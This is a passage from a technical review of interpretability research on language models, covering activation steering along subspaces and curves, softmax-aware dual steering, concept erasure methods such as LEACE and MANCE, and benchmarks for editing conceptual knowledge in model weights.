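The baseline could also fail because it moves activations in directions that ordinary text may never use, since a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions lies almost entirely outside any 16 of them. Such movement could be harmful whether or not the directions in L have anything to do with the concept. The benchmark lacks two baselines that would help to decide this, one using the mean alone, without noise, and one sampling around the mean in a random subspace with as many dimensions as the recovered one.

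It does have a control of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "rain" and "computer". If the methods recover real structure, these nouns should score low, and their scores should improve as the subspace gains dimensions, because unrelated words need more dimensions. The results for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. On Gemma-3-27B, and with some methods on Qwen-3.5-4B, some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns. In those cases, either the concept does not have one of the tested shapes or the methods failed to find it.

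### The comparison with prompting

For the prompting baseline, the researchers told the model to make a concept, such as animals, the central subject of its answer, and added three worked examples. Gemma-3-1B often failed to comply, and prompting scored 0.98 on it, below every affine subspace. The three larger models complied almost every time, and prompting had the highest overall score on each of them.

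The subspaces kept one advantage over prompting on the larger models: they spread their answers more evenly over categories. On Qwen-3.5-4B, they scored 0.78 to 0.80 out of 1 on this part of the diversity score, while prompting scored 0.62. Prompting gave more variety among individual members. A prompted model may name many different animals but favour mammals and birds, though a prompt that also asked for fish and insects could probably correct that.

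Someone who wants a capable model to write about animals therefore has little reason to compute the shape of "animal". Prompting is a weaker alternative for unlearning, because a prompt is easy to remove and leaves the model's knowledge in place. But the benchmark tests only whether a shape can steer a model towards a concept. A shape that makes a model mention animals in unrelated answers might not help stop it from discussing animals.

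### Members that the methods never saw

The researchers repeated each test with ten different subsets of the examples. For animals, countries, plants and vehicles, half of the subsets left out a whole category, and the other half left out individual members across all categories. They then counted how many members in the steered answers were absent from the examples. This count helps show whether a shape found from dogs, cats and horses would also cover otters.

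On Gemma-3-1B, steering with the subspace built from differences between class means produced 72 unseen animals on average, compared with 41 for the single difference-in-means direction. For vehicles, the gap was wider, at 73 to 29. On Gemma-3-27B, the single direction produced more animals (43) than any of the five affine subspaces (29 to 35). A group of sparse-autoencoder directions produced 57, more than any of these.

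These counts show that steering can bring up members that nobody listed, but not that the shape contains those members. A model pushed into writing about animals may name an otter because it has learned that otters are animals, wherever the activation for "otter" lies. Counts for prompting and for random samples around the mean would help to separate these possibilities, but Appapogu and colleagues report counts only for the recovered shapes. Their extraction rules also accept animal words used in another sense, such as "Python" for the programming language, which may inflate the totals.

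### How to add a polytope to the benchmark

Appapogu and colleagues use five geometries: single directions, affine subspaces, collections of directions, mixtures of Gaussians and curves. They mention polytopes as another form that a concept may take, but do not include a bounded polytope. Adding one would be simple, because the benchmark only needs a way to sample points from it.

The corners could be the mean activations μ₁ to μ_K of K classes, such as the 30 animals in the benchmark or their six categories. To sample a point, one draws random weights that are never negative and add up to one, and takes the weighted average:

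s = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_Kμ_K

These corners would be activations from a middle or late layer, not whitened unembedding vectors.

The choice of weights affects how far the samples lie from the centre. A standard way to draw the weights is from the symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which has one parameter, a. At a = 1 every set of weights is equally likely, and smaller values give most of the weight to a few corners. The root-mean-square distance of the samples from the centre is that of the corners divided by √(Ka + 1), where K is the number of corners.

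| Corners | a | Distance from the centre, as a share of the corners' distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 categories | 1 | 0.38 |
| 30 animals | 1 | 0.18 |
| 30 animals | 0.1 | 0.50 |

With 30 corners and equally likely weights, nearly all the samples would be close to the centre. The polytope might then score well on Gemma-3-1B, but only because the centre does. A fair test would use several values of a.

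Testing whether the polytope's boundary matters would also require matching points outside it. If m is the mean of the corners, each sample s has a mirror image 2m − s in the same affine subspace and at the same distance from m. The mirror image has weights 2/K − wᵢ, where K is the number of corners and wᵢ are the weights of s. If the corners form a simplex, the mirror image is outside the polytope whenever any wᵢ is greater than 2/K, which is 1/15 for 30 animals. A polytope built from the unrelated nouns would be another control.

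### Curves for the days of the week

Curves are the only bent shape in the benchmark, and fitting one requires a concept whose members have a known order. Appapogu and colleagues therefore tested curves on the days of the week but not on unordered concepts such as animals. They fitted a smooth curve through the mean activations of the days and sampled points along it.

| | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
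|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.64 | 1.69 | 1.84 |
| Affine subspaces (five methods) | 1.70–1.72 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.76–1.84 |
| Prompting | 1.80 | 1.86 | 1.87 |

On Gemma-3-27B, the curve scored 1.93 and prompting scored 1.87. This is the benchmark's clearest case of a recovered shape beating prompting on a larger model. Prompting won on Qwen-3.5-4B, and on Llama-3.1-8B the curve scored below prompting and all five affine subspaces.

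The curve also had more information than the subspaces, because the researchers left out some of the days when fitting the subspaces. In a fairer comparison, where the curve is also fitted without some days, it only matches the best subspace on Gemma-3-27B and does worse than all of them on the other two models. There is also little need to fill gaps in a set of only seven days, because one can list them all.

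### Steering along a curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens on the way from one point on a curve to another, whereas the benchmark mixes in isolated points. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through these averages. For every pair of answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, they moved from one average to the other in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they put the activation into the model and recorded the next-token probabilities.

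The results matched what the circle account predicts. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, the total probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer.

To measure how unnatural the steered outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through the probabilities the model gives without steering. They then summed the distance between the steered probabilities and this curve over the whole path. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical.

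| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Following the curve reduced the total by a factor of 2.8 on average. Both methods used the same averages and differed only in the path between them, so this is good evidence that following a concept's shape can reduce unwanted effects during steering.

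Following the curve helps only when someone wants an intermediate value or stops partway. Both paths end at the same average activation, so the curve is no better than the straight line for simply changing the answer from Tuesday to Friday. The measure of off-target effects is also narrow. It covers only questions about the concept and treats every token outside the concept as a single category, so it could not detect, for instance, that steering the day had changed what the model says about a meeting on that day.

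Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. This supports a causal role for the curve more directly than replacing one day's activation with another's, because the search did not target the curve. However, the search covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions in which the researchers had fitted the curve, not the whole activation space.

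Another experiment comes closer to changing one property while holding another fixed. Wurgaft and colleagues placed arbitrary words on a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long sequence of words from a random walk between neighbours. The model learned the layout from the sequence, and they fitted a surface to its activations. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the surface changed the row of the predicted words but kept their column, and moving along the other did the reverse. A straight path again made the predictions jump. They show the separation between rows and columns in plots but do not quantify it.

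Other work also suggests that the benefit depends on curvature. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati and colleagues steered a model's predictions between distributions of numbers with different means. Steering along a straight line took the predictions far from the target distribution, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested the same idea on artificial data, with two classes on a surface of adjustable curvature in 512 dimensions. The nonlinear method did better than the linear one when curvature was high. If this also holds for real concepts, researchers could measure curvature first to predict whether a more complicated method is worth using, which is one way geometry might make manipulation easier.

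Fitting a curve also requires knowing a good deal about the concept in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) points out that the curve-fitting method requires choosing an arrangement, such as a line or a loop, before examining the data. It proposes a method that works without labels, but does not claim that a true smooth surface exists in the activations, since its data consist of a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise limit their conclusions to concepts with a known structure that appear directly in the next token. They leave open whether refusal, sycophancy or persuasion has a geometry one could steer along.

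### Steering that respects the softmax

The softmax can cause off-target effects even when the direction is right. In the six-token example, adding robin − dog raised the total probability of an animal from 0.50 to 0.58. Park and colleagues address this problem in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* with a method they call dual steering. In earlier work, they judged steering by differences between logits. They correct that emphasis in this paper because probabilities can change a great deal even when particular logit differences stay the same.

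The method uses a second way to describe the model's state. Instead of the final activation λ, one can use the average unembedding vector, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens:

φ(λ) = Σ P(y | x) γ(y)

Suppose β is a linear probe for a concept, such as the change from male to female. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of β to λ. Dual steering looks for a new activation whose φ differs from the original by a multiple of β.

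An example with three tokens shows the difference. Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father", "mother" or "friend", and β is mother − father. The tokens' unembedding vectors are at right angles to each other and have length one, so φ is the list of their probabilities. The table gives these probabilities when each method has made "father" and "mother" equally likely.

| | father | mother | friend |
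|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Dual steering | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Ordinary steering makes "friend" more likely, although the word is unrelated to the change from male to female. Steering much further would instead drive the probability of "friend" towards zero. Dual steering moves probability directly from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". In the six-token example, it would shift probability from "dog" to "robin" and keep the total for animals at 0.50.

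Dual steering therefore tries to hold fixed the distribution that remains after each pair, such as "father" and "mother", is merged into one item. Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations that reach a chosen value on the probe, dual steering picks the one whose output distribution diverges least from the original. If the choice between male and female is also independent of the choice between pairs, the same activation changes the merged distribution as little as possible. The proof assumes a perfect probe, and they acknowledge that probes trained on real data may be imperfect.

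The method is also limited in how far it can move φ, which is a weighted average of unembedding vectors and so must stay inside their convex hull. This hull is a polytope whose corners come from the whole vocabulary, not from one concept. When a model is almost certain of its next token, φ is close to a corner and may have almost no room to move along β. The researchers therefore take small steps and add a correction that first spreads the probability over more tokens.

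Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, with changes such as English to French and the base form of a verb to its third-person form, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. They measured off-target effects in three ways: the total probability of the paired tokens, the divergence between the merged distributions before and after steering, and changes in the ranking of the merged items. In the main comparisons, dual steering did better on all three while reaching the same probability for the target concept. They plot these results as curves and give no single figure for the size of the improvement.

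Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well, mainly when β was the average difference between activations for the two sides of the concept. Adding that vector worked because it often kept the total probability of the pairs steady. Steering this way could still change the ranking of the merged items. Choosing a good direction therefore solves part of the problem without correcting for the softmax.

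Dual steering is evidence that geometry can reduce off-target effects, but it uses the geometry of the output layer. It needs only one probe direction for the concept and doesn't use a polytope, region or curve. The method is also hard to extend to a general concept such as "animal", because no particular word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog" in the way that "mother" is the counterpart of "father". Someone would first have to decide what the steering should leave unchanged.

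## Erasing a concept from activations

Concept erasure tries to make a concept undetectable in a model's activations, which is close to the reverse of steering towards it. How far this can succeed depends on the type of classifier used to detect the concept, and a complete mathematical answer exists only for linear classifiers.

### Equal means and linear readers

A linear classifier scores an activation by taking its dot product with a fixed vector and adding a constant. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that if every class of a concept has the same mean activation, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, under any convex loss function. They also proved the converse.

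One half of the proof is short. The average score over a class equals the score of the class's mean activation. For a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score (Jensen's inequality), so the classifier can do no better than if each activation were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are all equal, this replacement gives every class the same score.

Erasing a concept from linear readers therefore requires removing only a few dimensions. A concept with k classes has k means, and the differences between them span at most k − 1 dimensions. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an older Google language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An earlier method, INLP, removed 360 and still left some of the information readable.

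Many linear maps would make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and W whitens the activations. P projects onto the whitened directions in which the class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

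where δ is the difference between the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each activation moves along δ, but the distance depends on its dot product with Σ⁻¹δ.

Suppose activations have two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the classes differ only in the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero would erase the concept, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear estimate from the second, which is 0.8 times the second. This reduces the mean squared change to 0.36.

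The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the map, and only against linear readers. If one class has activations split evenly between −1 and 1 and the other has activations at 0, the means are equal, but a reader that checks the distance from zero is always right. Language models contain such information. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to the activations of 13 language models and then trained small neural networks to read the erased concepts. On average, these networks identified gender with 74% accuracy, compared with 54% for always guessing the larger class.

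This matters because the later layers of a language model also extract information nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear method from recovering a concept, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Three years later, *MUtE* (2026) still describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

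### Erasing one level of a hierarchy

A model with three animals shows what geometry can offer at its best. Suppose the vectors for dog, robin and trout are e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1). One can erase the species or the general concept "animal":

| | Before | Species erased | Animal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
| robin | (0, 1, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
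| trout | (0, 0, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

Species has three classes, so erasing it removes the two dimensions spanned by dog − robin and robin − trout. All three words end up at the same point. Their dot product with the animal vector, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is still 1/3, so the erasure leaves "animal" intact.

Erasing the animal direction instead subtracts 1/3 from every coordinate. The dot product with the animal vector falls to zero, but dog minus robin is still (1, −1, 0), so the species remain as far apart as before. Each edit leaves the other level unchanged because the animal direction is at a right angle to the differences between species, as the hierarchy theorem predicts for exact concept vectors. In this best case for the dissertation's claim, someone who knows the geometry can choose which level to remove and calculate the edit from three vectors, with no training.

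Even here, erasing the species is more thorough than erasing the animal direction. Once the species are erased, no classifier of any kind can tell a dog from a trout, but a classifier that recognises dogs, robins and trout can still identify each as an animal after the animal direction is removed.

If we add three plants, with vectors e₄, e₅ and e₆, removing the animal direction alone would leave the two categories with different means, so a linear classifier could still separate them. LEACE instead removes the difference between the means, which sends dog to (5/6, −1/6, −1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Both categories now have a mean of 1/6 in every coordinate, and linear classifiers fail. But each word's largest coordinate still identifies it, so a nonlinear classifier can pick out every animal by checking whether that coordinate is among the first three.

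A better description of the geometry cannot make it possible to erase "animal" completely and keep "dog" intact, because being a dog implies being an animal. An edit can hide "animal" from linear probes while keeping the narrower concepts below it, but some nonlinear probe could still recover it. Removing "animal" completely requires removing what distinguishes dogs, robins and trout from plants, including much of what identifies each of them.

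LEACE can also miss members of a concept that it wasn't fitted on. If animal words had no component in common, fitting LEACE to dog and robin against rose and oak would leave trout unchanged. In real models, animal words do share a component, so the edit should partly change trout too.

### Overlapping and correlated concepts

Real concept vectors often overlap, so erasing one concept can also remove part of another. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) calculate this loss for two unit vectors, A and B, whose cosine is ρ. Projecting out B leaves 1 − ρ² of A's squared length, which is only 19% when the cosine is 0.9.

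A linear map can remove B and preserve A exactly by projecting obliquely, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between A and B. This minimum is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99, and anything else in the stretched direction is amplified too. If A and B point in opposite directions, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

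Samanta and colleagues tested the opposite case in small autoencoders, networks that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. LEACE reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the mean squared error for A, from 0.020 to 0.044.

In the polytope account, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a step at a right angle to it, so the mammal and animal vectors overlap. If the animal vector and the step have equal length, projecting out the whole mammal vector removes half of the animal vector's squared length, while projecting out only the step removes none of it. Knowing the geometry could therefore reduce off-target effects, though the right angles in real models are only approximate.

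Correlation between concepts causes a different problem, even if their vectors are orthogonal. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are engineers, and the proportions are reversed for men. Let n be the mean activation for nurses and e the mean for engineers. If linear classifiers couldn't detect gender within each profession, women would have an overall mean of 0.8n + 0.2e and men 0.2n + 0.8e. Linear classifiers could therefore still detect gender across the whole dataset unless n = e, in which case they couldn't distinguish the professions either.

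An eraser therefore has to leave gender readable overall, leave it readable within professions, or remove the linear signal for profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two associated binary concepts. In tests of four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, the erased attribute was still detectable within groups after LEACE in every model. The paper proposes equalising the means within each group instead. On chest X-rays, this recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE, but by design it leaves whatever can be inferred about the erased attribute from the diagnosis itself.

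Erasing "animal" would run into the same problem with associated topics such as vets and zoos.

### More features than dimensions

The three-animal example has one dimension per word. A language model presumably represents far more features than it has dimensions. If so, their vectors cannot all be orthogonal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many features can fit if a linear reader must recover each one to within a fixed error.

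In their framework, every feature has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation in proportion to the feature's strength. Every feature also has a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation measures that strength. A feature's probe vector also picks up interference from every other active feature whose representation vector is not orthogonal to the probe vector.

Under the bound, the number of dimensions must grow roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Doubling the number of active features therefore takes about four times as many dimensions, while squaring the total number of features takes only about twice as many. A layer can store exponentially more features than it has dimensions, as long as any one text uses few of them.

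Garg and colleagues prove that this many dimensions suffice by using random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. If features were arranged this way, erasing one would remove only a small part of each of the others. Crowding alone therefore doesn't prevent selective erasure, but it becomes a serious problem when an edit removes many directions or when related features have strongly overlapping vectors.

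If decoding can be nonlinear, the number of dimensions needs to grow only about in proportion to the number of active features, not its square. A layer could therefore contain features that a nonlinear decoder can recover but a linear one cannot, and LEACE does not protect against nonlinear decoders. These bounds describe the best possible arrangement, and a trained model may use a worse one.

The difference between a feature's representation vector and its probe vector affects how one should erase the feature. Suppose "cat" has representation vector (1, 0) and probe (1, −1), while "happy" has representation vector (1, 1) and probe (0, 1). The representation vectors are 45 degrees apart, but both probes are exact because each is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector.

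A text about a cat that is not happy has activation (1, 0). Moving this activation along the cat's representation vector does not change the happiness probe's reading. The cat's probe vector is the wrong direction for the edit, because projecting it out moves the activation to (0.5, 0.5) and raises the happiness reading from 0 to 0.5, as if the cat were half happy.

LEACE removes the right direction if the features are independent, because the difference between the class means is then the representation vector for "cat". If texts about cats are happier than average, the difference also contains some of the vector for "happy", so the edit partly removes "happy" too.

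The angles between concept vectors therefore do not determine whether one can erase a concept selectively. Garg and colleagues prove that all the representation vectors can point in nearly the same direction while every feature stays linearly readable. The intuitive picture of one direction per feature, with right angles between features, holds only if the representation vectors and the vectors that read out the features all have lengths close to one.

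### Keeping edits on the data manifold

MANCE, from July 2026, directly tests whether using geometry reduces off-target effects. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural activations lie close to a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They hypothesize that, among edits with the same effect on the target concept, those that stay on this surface damage other concepts less.

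The method repeats three steps for 60 rounds:

1. Use a small neural network, trained to predict the concept, to find the direction in which each activation would change the prediction fastest.
2. Find the activation's nearest neighbours among unedited activations and compute the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies within these, giving more weight to those with more variation.
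3. Move the activation along the result by at most 10% of its average distance to those neighbours.

Avitan and colleagues retrain the predicting network every eight rounds because removing the most obvious trace of a concept can expose others. They also tested two extended versions. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ then also removes the two directions in which the spread of the classes differs most.

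The text experiments used activations from a middle layer of 13 models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers erased three concepts separately, each time checking a related concept that should survive. They erased sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) while checking answer preference, gender while checking profession, and the safety of a response while checking its helpfulness. The resulting 39 settings had 12,000 examples each.

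The researchers then trained a new nonlinear probe to predict the erased concept. Leakage is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the larger class, in percentage points. The researchers compared the methods under fixed limits on how much accuracy on the control concept could fall. The table shows each method's average leakage over the settings in which it stayed within the limit, and how many of those settings reached chance, meaning leakage of at most half a point.

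| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance / within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance / within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 / 38 | 18.6 | 5 / 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 / 38 | 13.7 | 8 / 39 |
| IGBP (nonlinear) | 9.5 | 4 / 37 | 9.4 | 4 / 38 |
| Obliviator (nonlinear) | 4.3 | 13 / 39 | 4.0 | 13 / 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 / 35 | 1.8 | 24 / 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 / 38 | 0.7 | 29 / 39 |
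| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 / 33 | 0.0 | 34 / 38 |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 | 7 / 20 | 10.0 | 11 / 32 |

MANCE++ erased the concepts far more completely than the earlier methods at the 5-point limit. The gain was largest for gender, which is hard to separate from profession. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator, the best earlier method, did so in none. At the 1-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance in only three models.

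Some of the advantage may come from how the methods were scored. Iterative methods produce a new set of edited activations at each round, and the researchers reported the round with the least leakage on the test data. They used the validation data only to decide when to stop training the probes. This favours methods with many rounds to choose from over LEACE, which produces a single result.

The version in the last row of the table is the most relevant to the hypothesis. It has the same preparation and predicting network, but follows the full direction instead of the part on the estimated surface. It stayed within the 1-point limit in only 20 settings and leaked much more. Avitan and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the manifold constraint.

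That conclusion is too strong, because the unconstrained version also lacks the limit on how far each activation may move. Avitan and colleagues gave it a fixed step size of 29.31, the average in MANCE++. In MANCE, the distance an activation moves is the step size times the activation's component along the chosen direction. Suppose two activations may each move a distance of 1, and their components are 0.02 and 1. MANCE gives them step sizes of 50 and 1, which average 25.5. Using 25.5 for both would move the first by 0.51 and the second by 25.5. If the unconstrained version uses the same update rule, it could damage other concepts just by moving some activations much too far.

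A cleaner comparison would give both versions the same distance limit for every activation. Another useful control would replace the estimated surface directions with the same number of random ones. Until someone runs these tests, the results are good evidence that the whole method works, but weaker evidence for the hypothesis behind it.

In the image experiments, the researchers erased each of 40 facial attributes from the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They checked each erasure against the five attributes least correlated with the target and, separately, the five most correlated. At the 5-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance for all 40 attributes with the least correlated controls, but with the most correlated ones it reached chance for 33 and failed for the other seven.

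The clearest failure is "male", whose correlation with "wearing lipstick" has a magnitude of about 0.8. With the correlated controls, MANCE++ left 37.3 points of leakage at both the 3-point and 5-point limits, the same as LEACE. With the uncorrelated controls, it reduced detection of "male" to chance even at the 1-point limit. Staying on the surface does not help much when two concepts are strongly correlated on it, because almost every path along the surface that removes one also changes the other.

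MANCE is also slow. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, it took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE, and it has to search for neighbours again for each new activation. Avitan and colleagues took all their measurements with probes. They did not put the edited activations back into a language model to see what it would write, so their experiments do not show that a model would stop using the concept.

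MANCE estimates the local surface from natural activations of every class and never computes the shape of the target concept. This matters for the dissertation's claim because MANCE's results support the idea that geometry can make manipulation more precise, but give no reason to look for a concept's polytope.

### What erasure leaves in the model

Erasing a concept from one layer does not stop later layers from using it. For example, in the sentence "The whale surfaced and it breathed", early layers may copy information about the whale to the token "it". Editing the activation for "whale" in a middle layer would not change that copy. Later layers can also make nonlinear traces of a concept linearly readable again.

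This makes single-layer results hard to interpret. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the predictions changed only mildly up to layer 8 and most at layer 11. They concluded that the concept's causal effect is concentrated in layer 11. The pattern could also arise because erasing the concept earlier leaves the model more layers in which to rebuild it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that a missing effect does not prove a feature is irrelevant, because it can reflect redundant computation.

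The effect of erasing a concept can change direction between layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), erasing negation at layer 6 of BERT lowered accuracy on an inference test from 59% to 45.7%, while erasing it at some other layers raised accuracy.

To close these gaps, Belrose and colleagues developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the map for the first layer, apply it, and then fit the next layer's map to the activations that result, continuing through the model. Fitting all the maps to the unedited model would not work reliably, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

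Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. In Pythia-12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with token frequencies alone. Some of this damage is expected, since almost every word has a part of speech that helps predict the next one. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, and "animal" would be one.

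Like any edit to activations, scrubbing also leaves the weights unchanged, so without the LEACE maps the model still knows that whales breathe air.

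## Editing the weights, and testing whether the shape helps

An edit to a model's weights stays in every copy of the model, along with any mistakes in the edit. Editing a general concept leaves more room for mistakes than editing a single fact, because many other facts depend on the concept.

### What an edit to "bird" has to achieve

Suppose someone wants a model to hold that birds are cold-blooded. Changing its answer to "Are birds warm-blooded?" is only the start.

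| Requirement | Test question | Answer after a good edit |
|---|---|---|
| Members inherit the change | Is a penguin warm-blooded? | No |
| Parent and sibling concepts stay the same | Is a bat warm-blooded? | Yes |
| The change holds in other words and in reasoning | Does a robin need the sun to warm up? | Yes |
| The change persists | The same questions after more training | The same answers |

The edit should also leave the model's other knowledge of birds unchanged, such as that robins have feathers and lay eggs. Unlearning has much the same requirements, except that the model should end up with no answer about penguins instead of a new one.

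Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested several of these requirements with ConceptEdit, a benchmark of 452 concepts. Each edit gives one concept the definition of another, so a publisher could be defined as a very tall building. The researchers checked whether the model gave the new definition, whether it did so for reworded prompts, and whether the definitions of other, randomly chosen concepts stayed the same. They also checked whether the model still classed a former member, such as Victoria University Press, as belonging to the concept.

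They compared fine-tuning, a prompt that states the new definition, and two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME makes a small change to one matrix in an MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. MEMIT spreads a similar change over several layers. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when both definitions came from the same broad class.

| | New definition | Reworded prompts | Other concepts unchanged | Member leaves the concept |
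|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 90% | 85% | 0.7% |
| ROME | 92% | 71% | 93% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 78% | 90% | 31% |
| Prompt | 89% | 87% | 77% | 4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new definitions, and it did best when the model wrote definitions freely, with 366 of the 452 closer to the new version than the old. But it left almost every member where it was, so a model can recite a new definition without applying it.

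ROME and MEMIT moved about a third of members out of the edited concept in LLaMA-2, but only 11% and 17% in Mistral-7B. Even a third is hard to interpret, because the score counts only members that leave. A model that denied every membership would get a perfect score. The benchmark does not check whether the model now classifies skyscrapers as publishers, and it does not specifically test sibling concepts, where off-target effects are most likely.

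*TAXI* tests inheritance in the other direction, by moving one member into a new category. For example, a model edited to classify a cobra as a kind of dog should also predict that it barks. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) wrote 976 such edits and applied them to Llama-2-7B. The edits named only the new category, so the model had to infer the member's new properties. For comparison, 19 people each answered 100 questions about a sample of the edits.

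| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the new category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | – |
| Properties that should change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Properties that should stay | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Guessing would score about 0.25. The unedited model scored lower than that on the properties that should change, because the old property was among the choices. Part of ROME's shortfall comes from edits that failed. If the failed edits left the model unchanged, the successful ones scored about 0.51 on these properties, which is still far below the human score.

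The in-context method began each question with a sentence such as "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog". The model scored only 0.47 even with the new category stated in the prompt, so some of the difficulty must come from its reasoning rather than from the edits. Llama-2-7B is old and small, and current models would probably do better.

Concept edits also seem to persist less well than edits to facts. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that after ROME made 100 ConceptEdit changes to LLaMA-2-7B in sequence, both the success of the edits and the model's general abilities were very low. Both were still relatively high after 100 sequential edits to facts.

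There is less evidence on editing concepts than on editing facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that most research on model editing has focused on facts such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", because they have a clear unit to change and established measures of success. It leaves open whether patterns found for these facts hold for other kinds of learning.

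### From output words to stored facts

Because the polytope account covers only which words a model produces, an edit based on it could leave most of the model's knowledge of birds in place. Suppose a model completes "A robin lays" with "eggs" 80% of the time and with "bird" 0.1% of the time. Making the word "bird" impossible would raise the probability of "eggs" only to 80.08%.

If "robin", "sparrow" and every other bird name were blocked, the model could still produce "eggs", "feathers" and "nest". Blocking those words too would damage its answers about turtles, pillows and wasps.

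A language model does most of the processing needed to recall a fact before the output layer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) describe two stages in how a model answers questions about which sport an athlete plays. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the sport to the activation for the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later parts of the model read this information and turn it into the next word. Editing the extraction stage can stop the model from giving the answer in one format but leave the information available for another.

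Output-word (unembedding) vectors can still help in searching earlier layers. Each MLP adds vectors to the activations, and the dot product of one of these MLP vectors with a token's unembedding vector indicates how strongly the MLP vector promotes that token. One could use Park and colleagues' concept vectors in the same way, to find MLP vectors that promote bird names as a group. This would find parts of the model that help it name birds, but could miss parts that contain knowledge about birds in another form.

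### UNLEARN and the overlap between tasks

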